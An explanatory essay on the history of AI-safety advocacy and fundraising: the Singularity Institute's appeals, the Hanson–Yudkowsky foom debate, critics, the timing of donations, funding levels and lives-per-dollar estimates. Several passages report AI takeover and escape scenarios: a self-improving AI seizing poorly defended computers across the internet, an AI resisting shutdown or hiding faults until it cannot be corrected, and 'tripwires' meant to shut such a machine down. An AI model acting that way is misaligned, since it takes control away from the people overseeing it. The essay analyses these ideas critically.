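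The minimum is also less secure for some problems than for others. Yudkowsky and colleagues called human ingenuity a bottleneck in eradicating disease and averting nuclear risks. It clearly is one for diseases that nobody knows how to cure. But measles was still killing hundreds of thousands of children a year in the early 2000s, decades after the invention of a cheap vaccine, and preventing those deaths depended more on money and delivery than on ingenuity.

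Like Yudkowsky in his plan of 2000, Bostrom hoped that a superintelligence would protect people from weapons made with nanotechnology. If nanotechnology came first, humanity would have to survive both technologies. If superintelligence came first, it might remove the risk from nanotechnology. If each carried a 20% chance of catastrophe, facing both would give a 36% chance, while facing only superintelligence would give 20%. Bostrom concluded that the safest course was to build superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible".

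The two parts of that advice can conflict. If hurrying raised the risk from superintelligence from 20% to 40%, going slowly and facing both dangers would be safer in this example. Bostrom's argument gives a donor a reason to prefer one order of inventions, but it doesn't establish how much care to give up for speed.

### Fear and hope in the same appeal

Advocates' hopes and fears both depended on advanced AI being very powerful. A machine too weak to cure ageing would probably also be too weak to exterminate humanity, so a donor who took one prospect seriously had reason to consider the other. The good outcome also depended on the machine having the right goals.

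Advocates said advanced AI was both promising and dangerous, and each claim helped answer an objection to the other. Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, had suggested in 2000 that governments could restrict AI because of its dangers, but Yudkowsky and colleagues answered that its benefits and competitive advantages would make a restrictive treaty hard to enforce. The dangers, in turn, were a reason for companies not to simply build AI for its benefits. That left research on making AI safe, which the institute wanted donors to fund.

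When the institute asked for money at the end of 2011, it reused Jaan Tallinn's statement from the previous year's appeal. *Singularity Institute $100,000 end-of-year fundraiser only 20% filled so far* (Louie, 2011) quotes him on humanity's place as the dominant species: "This century we are going to cede that crown to machines". The line leaves room for both hope and fear, since the machines could rule well or badly.

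The line suits a fundraiser, but it is much more certain than the institute's own 2010 paper, which expressed little confidence that human-level AI would arrive in the next few decades. One reader who replied to the appeal doubted that AI was the greatest existential risk, naming climate change, asteroids and engineered pathogens as rivals. The reader also pointed out that far more people make decisions that affect climate change than decisions that affect AI.

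### Hanson's objection

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, accepted that new technology could transform the world economy but doubted that one machine would do it alone. He debated this with Yudkowsky on a blog in late 2008, and MIRI later collected the exchange as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). "Foom" was their word for an AI very rapidly increasing its own abilities.

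Hanson began with an imaginary company called UberTool, whose tools are useful for improving one another. It plans to keep improving them in secret until it can suddenly enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what evidence would persuade an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance of working. By his count, only three bursts of mutual improvement in human history had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

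Hanson then described the person who had come closest to trying this. In 1962, Douglas Engelbart saw that computers could help people build better computer tools. His team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. If a small group with a long lead could race ahead of everyone else, this one should have had a good chance. But Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and his team broke up. Hanson argued that useful tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users.

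Hanson also listed conditions that affect how far one competitor can pull ahead. Its lead grows if success depends on a few crucial choices or if winning once makes it easier to win again. The lead shrinks if competitors can copy its ideas, share its standards or sell it things it needs. Early life seems to have wiped out every rival form, but farming and industry spread much more evenly. Hanson thought this was mainly because information had come to leak more easily, which he considered a good sign for the future.

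Yudkowsky agreed with the factors on Hanson's list and added several of his own, including "recursivity" (how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its own further improvement) and how much the competitors differ in design. He thought these two, together with the advantage gained from earlier wins, explained why human brains had taken over the world while Engelbart had not. Engelbart's tools helped his team work but didn't redesign their brains, whereas an AI could redesign the system that made its discoveries. It might also seize poorly defended computers across the internet and defend them against other AIs.

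Hanson replied that he did not see why AIs would have more of this cumulative advantage than human teams with tools. Engelbart's example is a good reason not to assume that a head start will grow, but it is only one case, and Yudkowsky identified a real difference between Engelbart's team and a self-improving AI. Whether that difference is big enough depends on the returns to redesign, which neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky could measure in 2008. They debated the question again in person in June 2011.

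If Hanson was right, advanced AI would still concern everyone, much as industrialization did, but people's fates would depend on competition, law and the division of wealth rather than on the goals of a single machine. It would then be less urgent to fund one small group's theory of Friendly AI, and more useful to fund economists and lawyers.

### Whose concern was it?

The people who said the outcome concerned everyone were a small and unusual group that drew much of its early support from transhumanists and a few rich donors. In *Why Work Toward the Singularity?*, the institute admitted that it could not presume to speak even for its own volunteers and donors.

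Some critics thought the group's interest in the distant future drew attention away from people who were already suffering. Treder, writing for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, was willing to discuss the Singularity only with people who recognised that relieving suffering today was just as important as pursuing future technology. The AI researchers whom The New Yorker described in 2015 similarly complained that Bostrom's worries distracted from the benefits and moral problems of existing technology.

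Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile Torres, a philosopher, developed this into a criticism of the whole movement in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024). They traced the pursuit of AGI to a group of overlapping movements, including transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism, and traced those movements to twentieth-century eugenics. In their view, companies talk about safety and benefiting humanity to avoid accountability, while their systems harm marginalised people and concentrate power. They also argued that nobody can properly test a system as vaguely defined as AGI, and urged engineers to build systems for specific tasks.

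In *Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024), Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues examined the later community's career advice, web forums, forecasting, research and prize competitions. They concluded that the community's efforts to recruit people and to produce knowledge reinforce each other.

The standard defence is that an argument can be sound no matter who first made it. The origins of transhumanism have no bearing on whether a robot would resist being switched off. Defenders can also point out that Bostrom wanted everyone to share in the benefits, and that Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal gave the programmers no more say than anyone else. The institute spent less than $1 million in 2011, so it can't have diverted much money from other causes.

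This is a better answer to Gebru and Torres, who question whether the argument is true, than to Ahmed and colleagues, who examine how people came to believe it. If a community recruits people who already find its ideas convincing, then trains them, publishes their work and gives them prizes, their agreement provides little independent evidence for those ideas. A donor in 2011 therefore had good reason to look for critics outside the group, such as the sceptical members of the AAAI panel. A promise to share the benefits also doesn't give people a say in whether anyone should build the machine.

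The claim has since spread well beyond that group. The website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* still carries the original version, and *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, on the same site, predicts that superintelligence would most likely "just kill us". In September 2026, the Associated Press reported that the heads of AI firms, including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, had told the UN Security Council that AI could be a risk to all. Unlike the institute's early donors, these executives sell the technology they warn about, which gives them a commercial reason to exaggerate its power but also one to play down its dangers.

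## Why did donors have to pay, and why before the technology existed?

Advocates asked private donors to fund research on the safety of advanced AI decades before most experts expected the technology to arrive. If advanced AI concerned everyone, the obvious funders were governments, which tax everyone, and the companies that would build and sell it. Even a donor who agreed that nobody else would pay might think it wiser to keep the money invested until researchers knew what an AGI would look like.

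### Why companies and universities might not pay

Advocates argued that companies had little incentive to fund this research. A company that makes its AI more capable can charge more for it. If it spends two extra years making sure the AI's goals will stay benevolent, it bears the whole cost of the delay, while most of the benefit goes to people who are not its customers. A less careful competitor may reach the market first. Bill Joy had noticed in 2000 that companies, rather than armies, were developing the new technologies he feared, and that nobody made a profit by publicising the dangers.

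Companies have a reason to fix faults that their customers would notice, since a household robot that kept breaking the furniture would be hard to sell. But the advocates worried about faults that might stay hidden until an AI was too powerful to correct, and a company has little commercial reason to keep looking for those once its product passes its tests.

In a phone call with Jaan Tallinn in May 2011, Karnofsky argued that a group with unique insights into AGI ought to produce something it could sell along the way, such as better speech recognition or translation software (Karnofsky and Tallinn 2011, a paraphrased transcript that both men edited). Sales would bring the Singularity Institute money and prestige, and the attempt would give its staff a demanding goal to measure themselves against. Tallinn replied that he was looking for something like a cure for a terminal disease, and did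 not mind whether it had other uses.

His reply explains why donors might have to pay, since research without a saleable by-product earns nothing from customers. It also shows a drawback of relying on donors. If they can't judge the work, a charity can carry on doing bad safety research for years, whereas a company that makes bad translation software loses its customers.

Universities had begun to publish on AI and ethics by then. In its appeal at the end of 2011, which Louie posted, the institute mentioned new books from Cambridge University Press and MIT Press, and research funded by the American military on lethal force in autonomous robots. The institute argued that this work covered limited uses of AI and left out machines smarter than humans. That distinction seems fair, because rules about when an armed robot may fire are useful but don't help much with a machine that can rewrite its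 own rules.

*Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a response to Karnofsky's public criticism, listed several things that made Muehlhauser's organisation hard to run. Its subject resembled science fiction and apocalyptic religion, it lay further in the future than most people care about, and very few people could do the research. A young academic who needs grants and a permanent job has reason to avoid such a subject, even if she finds the argument for it convincing.

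Still, Oxford had housed the Future of Humanity Institute since 2005, which counts against the claim that universities would not take up the subject. But a private benefactor supplied the institute's initial funding, so it does not show that universities would pay for the research themselves.

### California or Oxford?

Muehlhauser thought the two institutes complemented each other. Oxford's name gave credibility to the Future of Humanity Institute's peer-reviewed papers, books and conferences. The Singularity Institute was freer to do things that would look odd in a university. His examples included Yudkowsky's long series of essays on rationality and *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, fan fiction that he said was surprisingly good at getting the attention of mathematicians and computer scientists.

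He expected that the Singularity Institute, with enough money, would be better placed to run an online encyclopedia of AI risk written by dozens of part-time researchers. It was also better placed to write up the open problems in Friendly AI, because Yudkowsky had spent far more time than anyone else on the mathematical ones.

Bostrom, who directed the Oxford institute, had said much the same. He found it easier to hire postdoctoral researchers and reach policymakers from inside a university, and thought an independent group could more easily hire people with unusual backgrounds. He said that if one of the two was about to close, a donor should probably support that one. If both were doing well, he expected people to disagree about which to support.

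Muehlhauser was defending the Singularity Institute, which he ran, so a donor had to discount his claim that it could reduce several kinds of AI risk more efficiently than anyone else. But he admitted that Oxford published more and had more credibility. He also reported that Oxford's researchers had concentrated on AI for the past nine months and planned to continue for at least another year. A donor who mainly wanted academic papers therefore had a good reason to give to Oxford.

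### How far a small gift could go

Very little money was going to this work, and advocates presented that as a reason to give. Peter Thiel called such giving a "very leveraged kind of philanthropy". A $100,000 donation would have covered about a tenth of the Singularity Institute's spending in 2011. Tallinn told Karnofsky that he knew of only two to five research groups in the world that cared about AGI safety, depending on how one counted.

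The usual reason to expect good value from a small field is that people do the most promising work first, so the first researcher on a subject has better problems to choose from than the thousandth. Open Philanthropy also cited neglect when it chose its priorities in 2016.

But a donor who pays for a tenth of an organisation doesn't necessarily do a tenth of some great good. A field can also be short of money because nobody has found useful work to do in it. Even Tallinn, one of the institute's largest donors, told Karnofsky that it seemed to have enough funding for what it was doing, though he wanted its staff to work out how they would use more. Thiel's argument was strongest for a donor who had seen a plan for using more money, and the institute published one three months after the call.

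### The alternatives: stop the technology, or let the state pay

Joy had proposed a cheaper alternative to decades of safety research, which he called relinquishment. He argued that because people could not build reliable defences against the most dangerous technologies, they should not develop them, and should stop pursuing certain kinds of knowledge if necessary. He knew that international agreements to do this were hard to reach, because the United Nations had failed to adopt a 1946 American plan for international control of atomic energy, and a nuclear arms race had followed.

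Within months, Ray Kurzweil (2000) answered him in *Promise and Peril*, arguing that people would develop these technologies anyway and that ethical guidelines and responsible oversight were the better response.

John McGinnis, a law professor at Northwestern University, replied at greater length in *Accelerating AI* (2010), comparing a ban on AI with the attempt to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. A bomb takes large facilities and resources that few groups other than states have, yet international bodies had still struggled to stop Iran and North Korea. AI would be far harder to police because there were many possible routes to it and a researcher could work in a garage. Joy had also suggested that scientists take an oath, like the Hippocratic oath, not to do research that might lead to machines displacing humanity. McGinnis expected many scientists to refuse, and he expected others to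 break the oath for money or because their governments would not let them keep it. Even a sincere scientist, he argued, could not tell which discoveries would eventually lead to AGI.

The argument about garages depends on AGI being cheap to build. If it takes enormous data centres, inspectors can look for them. In 2011 Tallinn was paying for research on building AI safely. He now also funds efforts to restrict AI, and his stated priorities include data-centre certification, speed limits and off-switches. Those measures make sense only if the most dangerous systems need equipment that governments can find.

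McGinnis wanted the American government to pay for research on Friendly AI. He did not think officials knew enough to write detailed requirements for it, or even to define the goal well enough to offer a prize. He therefore recommended copying the National Institutes of Health, which fund medical research through grants. Panels of computer scientists and cognitive scientists would review proposals and choose those that advanced AI and included proper safeguards. The programme would start small and grow if it proved useful. He noted that the Singularity Institute also thought a ban was infeasible but seemed to want the government to stay out of the subject altogether.

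His plan would have given the field far more secure funding than appeals on a blog, but it had two problems for anyone who accepted the advocates' case. The reviewers would have come from a profession whose leading members mostly doubted the danger, as the AAAI panel had shown the year before, so they might well have rejected the proposals the institute considered most important. McGinnis himself thought fears for humanity's survival were overblown, and he wanted the grants to speed up AI as well as make it safer. Private donors could fund unpopular work at once and choose research that did not hasten the technology. This is a good argument for some private funding but a weaker one for leaving the state out, because a donor could also have paid for lobbying to start a public programme.

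### Reasons to pay early

Yudkowsky and colleagues thought it best to prepare for an early arrival of AGI because nobody could rule one out. They did not forecast a date. AI researchers had been badly wrong before, most famously at the 1956 Dartmouth conference, where the founders of the field greatly underestimated how hard the problem was. But those mistakes don't prove that AGI will always be far away, and computers were getting faster, data sets were growing and companies were spending more on research.

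Cotton-Barratt (2015) generalized this in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*. Other things being equal, people should prefer to work earlier, and on risks that might come early, because they don't know when they will have to face each risk. For example, if there is a 20% chance that AGI arrives within 20 years, safety research that starts 20 years from now has a 20% chance of coming too late, while research finished this year would be ready whenever AGI arrived.

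Another reason to fund the work early was that some research has to happen in sequence, because each result depends on the one before. If a theory of stable goals needs five steps of four years each, it will take 20 years, and hiring five times as many people for only the last four won't produce the same result. The institute also wanted to train researchers for a profession that did not yet exist, which takes time as well.

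Early work can also change what others do later. Yudkowsky and colleagues admitted that learning how to reduce the risk would become easier as advanced AI came closer, so they wanted to begin with research that could guide other choices or that required a lot of gradual work. A good model of how AI might develop, for instance, could keep later scientists and funding agencies from spending years on the wrong problem.

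### Designing Facebook before the Internet

Karnofsky doubted that anyone could do useful technical work so early. On the call in 2011, Tallinn said he would like the institute to produce practical tools, such as "tripwires" (hidden mechanisms that would shut down an AGI if it began to behave unexpectedly). Karnofsky compared this to designing Facebook before anyone used the Internet, or before computers existed.

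Tallinn accepted the comparison but did not think it settled the matter. He put the chance of humanity dying in an AGI disaster at 10% or more, and said that a person with a terminal disease does not wait just because it may not be the ideal time to find a cure. He also compared the research to defusing a bomb.

Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, was also on the call and thought the bomb analogy assumed too much. There might be no bomb, or it might look quite different from what they imagined, and the actions they thought would defuse it might be the most likely to set it off. He wondered whether research at a company such as Google or Facebook would soon change everyone's idea of intelligent systems. Karnofsky added that people who know nothing about bombs are unlikely to think of anything that helps the bomb squad and should work on other important problems.

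Tallinn thought the burden of proof lay on anyone who said the institute's work could not be useful. But his estimate of the danger doesn't answer that objection. A terminal disease is a good reason to try a treatment that has a small chance of working, but not one that has no chance. The answer depends on whether the tools had any real chance of applying to the machines that people eventually built.

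The Facebook comparison has a weakness too. Nobody could have designed the website before computers existed, but Alan Turing described the general principles of a programmable computer in 1936, before anyone had built one. Unlike most detailed engineering, general theory can come long before the machine it describes. By that standard, the institute's mathematical research on stable goals was easier to defend in 2011 than work on tripwires for an AGI whose design nobody knew.

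According to *GiveWell interview with major SIAI donor Jaan Tallinn*, Karnofsky thought his disagreement with Tallinn had little to do with computer science. It concerned how to quantify uncertainty, how to act on low probabilities and how people would be likely to use a powerful AI. A donor who could not program was therefore better able to assess the dispute than he might have expected, though the remaining questions were still difficult.

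### Invest now and give later?

A donor who agreed with Karnofsky could still support the cause by investing the money and giving it away once researchers knew more. At a return of 5% a year after inflation, $100,000 becomes about $265,000 in 20 years, which would buy 2.65 times as much research if the price stayed the same. Giving now is better only if a year of research today is worth more than 2.65 times a year of research in 20 years.

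The threshold is sensitive to the assumptions:

| Assumption | What the saved $100,000 buys in 20 years, at today's prices | How much more valuable today's work must be |
|---|---|---|
| The price of research keeps pace with inflation | $265,000 | 2.65 times |
| Researchers' pay rises 2% a year faster than inflation | $179,000 | 1.79 times |
| The price keeps pace with inflation, but there is a 20% chance that AGI arrives first and the money is useless | $212,000 on average | 2.12 times |

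In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Toby Ord, a philosopher at the Future of Humanity Institute, considered the same problem for work rather than money. He started with what he called nearsightedness, meaning that people see a danger less clearly the further away it is. Someone who spends a decade trying to make self-improving AI safe may later learn that another risk was greater, that a different part of the AI problem mattered more, or that regulation would have helped more than technical work. She may also learn that ordinary AI researchers would have solved her problem anyway. In these cases, she would have achieved more by working later, when she knew what was needed.

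If nothing else mattered, everyone should wait. Ord then gave four reasons to do certain kinds of work early:

- **Course setting.** If a movement is heading in the wrong direction, it gains more from an early correction than from a late one.
- **Self-improvement.** A person who gets a degree at 22 can use it for longer than one who gets it at 50. An organisation similarly benefits for longer if it becomes efficient early.
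- **Growth.** Early work can bring in money and people that do more work later. Ord thought that one hour spent on building a movement could well produce a hundred hours of work in the future.
- **Serial depth.** Some projects consist of stages that people must complete in order, as builders must finish one storey of a skyscraper before starting the next.

Ord was least certain about serial depth. The examples he knew from business involved delays of a couple of years at most, which would not justify starting research several decades ahead. He also warned against growing a movement as fast as possible, because new members might change its values or make it more likely to collapse.

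He estimated the time available from a Future of Humanity Institute survey of 174 experts. Their median date for a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among the most prominent AI researchers, which left about 25 to 35 years. He thought that over such a period, specific research done now could quite plausibly have less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later, while early work on growth or direction could be worth ten times as much.

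By those estimates, the best advice for the donor with $100,000 depends on what the money buys. If research today is worth a tenth of later research, the gift achieves as much as $10,000 would in 20 years, so the donor does far better to invest the money and give $265,000 then. If the money goes to growth that is worth ten times as much as later research, it achieves as much as $1 million would in 20 years, nearly four times the value of waiting. Ord offered both figures as plausible guesses, so they can't settle the matter, but each would have to be badly wrong to reverse the advice it supports.

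Ord's argument fits awkwardly with the institute's own account of itself. By his reasoning, the Summit, the blog and the visiting fellows may have been the best use of early money, even though they could look like distractions from the Friendly AI research that donors thought they were supporting. When MIRI shifted from public outreach to mathematics in 2013, it moved towards the kind of work that he thought people should mostly leave until later.

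Ord allowed for exceptions. Some early research might be necessary to find out whether the danger was real, to earn academic respect, or to keep a movement from becoming too abstract to hold its members. A donor could support MIRI's mathematics on those grounds, but she would have to judge it by whether it attracted good researchers and informed later decisions, even if nobody used the theorems in a machine.

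### Who pays now

Private donors still pay for a lot of AI safety work, but the field now has far more money than it used to. The figures below are estimates based on published grants and funders' announcements, and some money may be counted twice because funders also give through one another.

| Funder | AI safety grants in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy | $400 million | $1 billion |
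| Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors | $60 million | $350 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund, which Tallinn finances | $35 million | $30 million |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30 million | $100 million |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million |

The six together gave about $535 million in 2025, roughly 560 times what the Singularity Institute spent in 2011. Coefficient Giving supplied three-quarters of it, mostly from the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The field depends heavily on a few rich donors, as the institute did in its early years.

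The OpenAI Foundation complicates the old argument that companies profit from capability rather than caution. It is a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, so it has more to give when the company's AI sells well. AI companies also employ safety researchers, though it is hard to count how much they spend on safety, since research that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better product. Advocates who made the old argument underestimated this overlap, but they may still have been right about dangers that customers never notice.

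Governments have also started to pay. In July 2025, Britain's AI Security Institute announced a £15 million fund, with contributions from companies and charities, for research on keeping AI systems under control and in line with human intentions. The fund looks a lot like the modest grant programme that McGinnis proposed for another country 15 years earlier. It is small compared with private funding, which suggests that advocates were right not to wait for the state.

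The growth in funding strengthens Thiel's argument for giving early. A donor who gave $100,000 in 2011 paid for about a tenth of the Singularity Institute's work that year. If he had invested the money at 5% instead, he would have had about $198,000 by 2025, or 0.04% of what the six funders gave. The field would have needed his money much less by then, although he would have known much more about AI.

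### When forecasters expect AGI

The argument from uncertain dates has also held up, because forecasters still disagree by decades. Some of the evidence for an early date comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do. It measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model can complete half the time. In January 2026 it listed time horizons of 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for the later Claude Opus 4.5. METR (2026) estimated that the horizon had doubled every 131 days since 2023, compared with every 165 days on its older set of tasks. A correction in March lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%.

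By May, METR estimated that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure longer ones. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about the January figures, treated the recent pace as a sign that AGI might be about three years away, although it expected progress to slow in 2026 or 2027. But METR mostly tests software tasks with clear criteria for success, so a model that can do a day's programming may still be unable to run a laboratory or win a court case.

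The typical forecast is much later in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from June 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If it does arrive by then, the median year was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, people with an excellent record at predicting events. The institute defined AGI strictly, as an AI that outperforms nine out of ten professionals in every occupation that isn't mainly physical. It has also said that recent test results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

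The experts' estimate of 2050 matches the one given by the most prominent researchers in the survey Ord used in 2014, although the two surveys asked different questions. If AGI does arrive in 2050, a donor who set money aside in 2011 for 20 years will still have nearly two decades to spend it well, but if it arrives in 2029, the money will become available two years too late.

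## How much good was a donated dollar said to do?

In 2009 Anna Salamon of the Singularity Institute estimated that each dollar donated to AI research would save about eight lives. A few years later, GiveWell estimated that a charity giving out mosquito nets saved a life for roughly $1,600. By Salamon's figure, AI research would save nearly 13,000 times as many lives per dollar.

Estimates of this kind all use the same formula:

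lives saved per dollar = lives at stake × reduction in the probability of catastrophe ÷ cost

Suppose a flood would kill a million people, and a $10,000 repair to a dam makes the flood one percentage point less likely. The repair saves 10,000 lives on average, or one per dollar, although in 99 cases out of 100 it makes no difference. Engineers can estimate all three numbers from records of past floods. For AI, philosophers worked hard to estimate how many lives were at stake, but nobody had measured how much a given sum of money would reduce the danger.

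### Counting the lives

The simplest count of the people affected was everyone alive, about seven billion in 2010. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, argued for also counting people who might live later. He pointed out that a technologically advanced civilisation could support an enormous number of happy lives across the reachable universe, and that every year of delay in developing one loses some of those lives. If ten billion people could live around an average star, the cluster of galaxies that includes our own could hold 10²³ people, and each second of delay would lose more than 10¹³ potential lives.

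That loss alone would be a reason to hurry, as Yudkowsky wanted to in his 2000 plan, but Bostrom concluded that safety mattered far more than speed. The galaxies will last for billions of years, so even a million-year delay would lose only a small fraction of the total, while extinction would lose all of it. He estimated that lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point was worth a delay of more than ten million years.

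In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), he made a more modest calculation that left out space travel and minds running on computers. If a billion people live on Earth at any one time for the next billion years, they will have 10¹⁸ years of life between them, or 10¹⁶ lives of a hundred years each. (The version that Muehlhauser quoted to Karnofsky in 2012 gives the total as 10¹⁸ "human lives" and then reasons from 10¹⁶. The larger number appears to be years of life.) Bostrom then supposed that someone reduced the risk of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point, which is one chance in 100 million, or 10⁻⁸:

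10¹⁶ lives × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸ lives

So a reduction in risk far too small for anyone to detect would be worth 100 million lives. To turn this into lives per dollar, a donor also needs to know what the reduction would cost, which Bostrom's calculation doesn't show. If it cost $1 million, each dollar would save 100 lives. If it cost $1 trillion, saving a life would cost $10,000, and mosquito nets would be better value.

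The choice of whose lives to count matters just as much. This table keeps the assumed price of $1 million for one chance in 100 million:

| Whose lives count | Lives at stake | Lives saved per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone alive in 2010 | 7 billion | 0.00007, or one life for about $14,000 |
| Everyone who could live on Earth over the next billion years | 10¹⁶ | 100 |
| Minds that could run on computers across the reachable universe, by Bostrom's estimate | 10⁵² | 10³⁸ |

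Many people don't think failing to create a future person is as bad as letting a living person die. In his *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute*, Muehlhauser accepted that the argument would not persuade them and said he was appealing to those who also care about future people. He expected most of those people, on reflection, to make preventing extinction their first priority.

Bostrom's count also depends on a sharp distinction between extinction and lesser disasters. A disaster that killed 99% of humanity would kill about seven billion people, but if the survivors rebuilt, that would be less than a millionth of the 10¹⁶ lives lost through extinction. In Open Philanthropy's *conversation on existential risk* (2014), Karnofsky told Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser that he was interested in global catastrophes generally, and didn't think a very sharp distinction between them and existential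 risks was important.

### A case where the other numbers exist

In *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction* (2007), Jason Matheny, who had worked in public health, did the calculation for a better-understood danger, asteroid impacts. He put the chance of an asteroid causing extinction within a century at one in a million and assumed that a $20 billion system for finding and deflecting asteroids would halve it. If ten billion people would otherwise live on Earth for another 1.6 million years, the future holds 1.6 × 10¹⁶ years of life, and the system would save eight billion of those years on average, at a cost of $2.50 each.

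Matheny's conclusion didn't depend on humanity having a very long future. When he assumed that humanity was certain to die out within 1,000 years anyway, the cost rose to $4,000 per year of life, which is still less than rich countries pay for many medical treatments.

Astronomers can use craters to estimate how often large asteroids hit the Earth, and engineers can estimate what a telescope would cost. There is no comparable record of past AI disasters, and nobody in 2007 could say what a working safety method would cost. Matheny's paper is good evidence that preventing extinction can be cheap, but it doesn't show that a gift to the Singularity Institute would prevent it.

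### Salamon's eight lives per dollar

Salamon tried to supply the missing numbers in her closing talk at the 2009 Singularity Summit, "How much it matters to know what matters: A back of the envelope calculation". The summit was held in New York on 3 and 4 October and drew more than 800 people (Orban, 2009, *Singularity Summit 2009*). According to an unimpressed reporter for The New Atlantis (2009), she spent much of the talk arguing that people act out of habit and should write down rough estimates before making important decisions.

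Her own estimate multiplied four probabilities, which a listener repeated in *Back of the envelope calculations around the singularity*:

- an 80% chance that humanity would build advanced AI before something else destroyed it
- an 80% chance that AI without safeguards would kill everyone
- a 40% chance that people would manage to build safeguards
- a 30% chance that current work would be what saved them

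The product is just under 8%, which the listener gave as 7%. By the listener's account, this was the chance that current work would save the world, though The New Atlantis guessed that it was the chance of the world ending. The difference is large, since the first two numbers alone give a 64% chance that AI would wipe out humanity if nobody built safeguards.

Seven per cent of seven billion people is about 490 million lives. Salamon then divided the benefit by the effort. About twelve and a half minutes into the recording, she says, "Per $100 of funding, also something like 800 lives." Readers quoted this line when discussing a fundraising appeal by the Singularity Institute (2011). She gave the same figure for half a day of someone's time. The same point was on the slide behind her, so it was not a casual aside.

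The figure of eight lives per dollar is therefore hers, but in 2013 the blogger Alexander Kruel wrongly attributed to her the claim that a dollar donated to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute saved eight lives. In the recording she was talking about funding in general, although she ended by urging the audience to support the institute. She also told them not to trust the calculation too much, because it contained many simplifications, and to redo it more carefully if the stakes looked high.

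She weakened that warning by adding that she had discussed the estimate with many people and that the bargain seemed robust. She thought the figure might be ten times lower if AI developed gradually, but that this would still be extraordinarily good. Muehlhauser later said he definitely disagreed that the estimate was so robust. Salamon came to agree with him, writing that the issue now looked more complicated than it had in 2009 and that her estimate was lower, though still high.

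At eight lives per dollar, saving 490 million lives through the 7% reduction in risk would cost about $60 million. A donor who accepted that rate also had to believe that the institute's spending in 2010 lowered the chance of human extinction by about one in 1,400. This is less absurd than eight lives per dollar sounds, and some readers of LessWrong found odds of that order plausible. It is still a lot to expect from a year in which much of the effort went into a conference and a fellowship programme.

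Salamon's figure implies that about $9 would buy the one-in-100-million reduction, rather than the $1 million used in the table above. Her total is lower than 100 lives per dollar only because she counted just the people already alive. With Bostrom's 10¹⁶ future lives, her price would give more than ten million lives per dollar.

The listener who repeated her numbers accepted them for a world in which intelligence has a clean mathematical theory, but he thought that world only 20% likely. He thought it three times as likely that intelligence is messy and that programmers would have to proceed by experiment. In that case, research on making messy AI safe might save humanity, but he feared that the institute's advice would discourage it. He therefore suspected that a gift to the institute might lead to more deaths, which the formula would represent as a negative change in probability. Karnofsky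 made a similar charge in 2012.

One reader of the 2011 appeal wrote that if the eight-lives figure was right, he would give his money to the institute. Another replied to the same claim that a rough calculation that gives such an answer is probably wrong. Karnofsky soon expressed that suspicion as a formula.

### What is another researcher worth?

Owen Cotton-Barratt, a mathematician at Oxford, later suggested a more systematic way to estimate the missing number. In *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty* (2014), he considered research problems that might take a million dollars or a billion to solve. When people have little idea how hard a problem is, they can reasonably assume that each doubling of the money spent on it is about equally likely to solve it.

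Let z be the amount that people have already spent, and let p be the chance of success if total spending rises to y. The next dollar then has this chance of solving the problem:

p ÷ (z × ln(y/z))

Here ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose the world has spent $10 million on AI safety, and raising the total to $1 billion would lower the risk of extinction by one percentage point. The next dollar would lower the risk by about two chances in ten billion, saving an average of 1.5 of the seven billion people now alive. Hiring another researcher for a year at $100,000 would lower it by about one in 46,000, saving about 150,000 lives on average.

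These inputs are only an illustration, and p is still a guess. The formula is more useful for showing how the answer changes as a field grows. If the world had already spent $1 billion, and another hundredfold increase produced the same one-percentage-point change, the next dollar would do a hundredth as much good. That supports Thiel's claim that early gifts had unusual leverage, provided that the early researchers' work turned out to help.

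### Pascal's mugging

With 10⁵² lives at stake, a project needs only one chance in 10⁵⁰ of preventing extinction to save 100 lives on average. Almost any activity might have that much chance, including prayer and writing to a newspaper, so the calculation does little to help a donor choose between them.

Yudkowsky had described the underlying problem in 2007 and named it "Pascal's mugging", after Blaise Pascal's argument that a small chance of infinite happiness in heaven justifies belief in God. In his story, a stranger threatens to use magic powers from outside our universe to kill an unimaginably large number of people unless the victim gives him five dollars. The victim is almost sure that the stranger is lying, but the stranger can name a number so large that even a minuscule chance that he is telling the truth outweighs the five dollars. If the victim becomes more sceptical, the stranger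 can name a larger number with only a few more symbols.

Yudkowsky didn't think anyone should pay, but he worried that an AI designed to maximise expected value might. He presented the case as an unsolved problem in how such a machine should reason. This was awkward for the institute, because critics could say that its appeal to donors had the same form.

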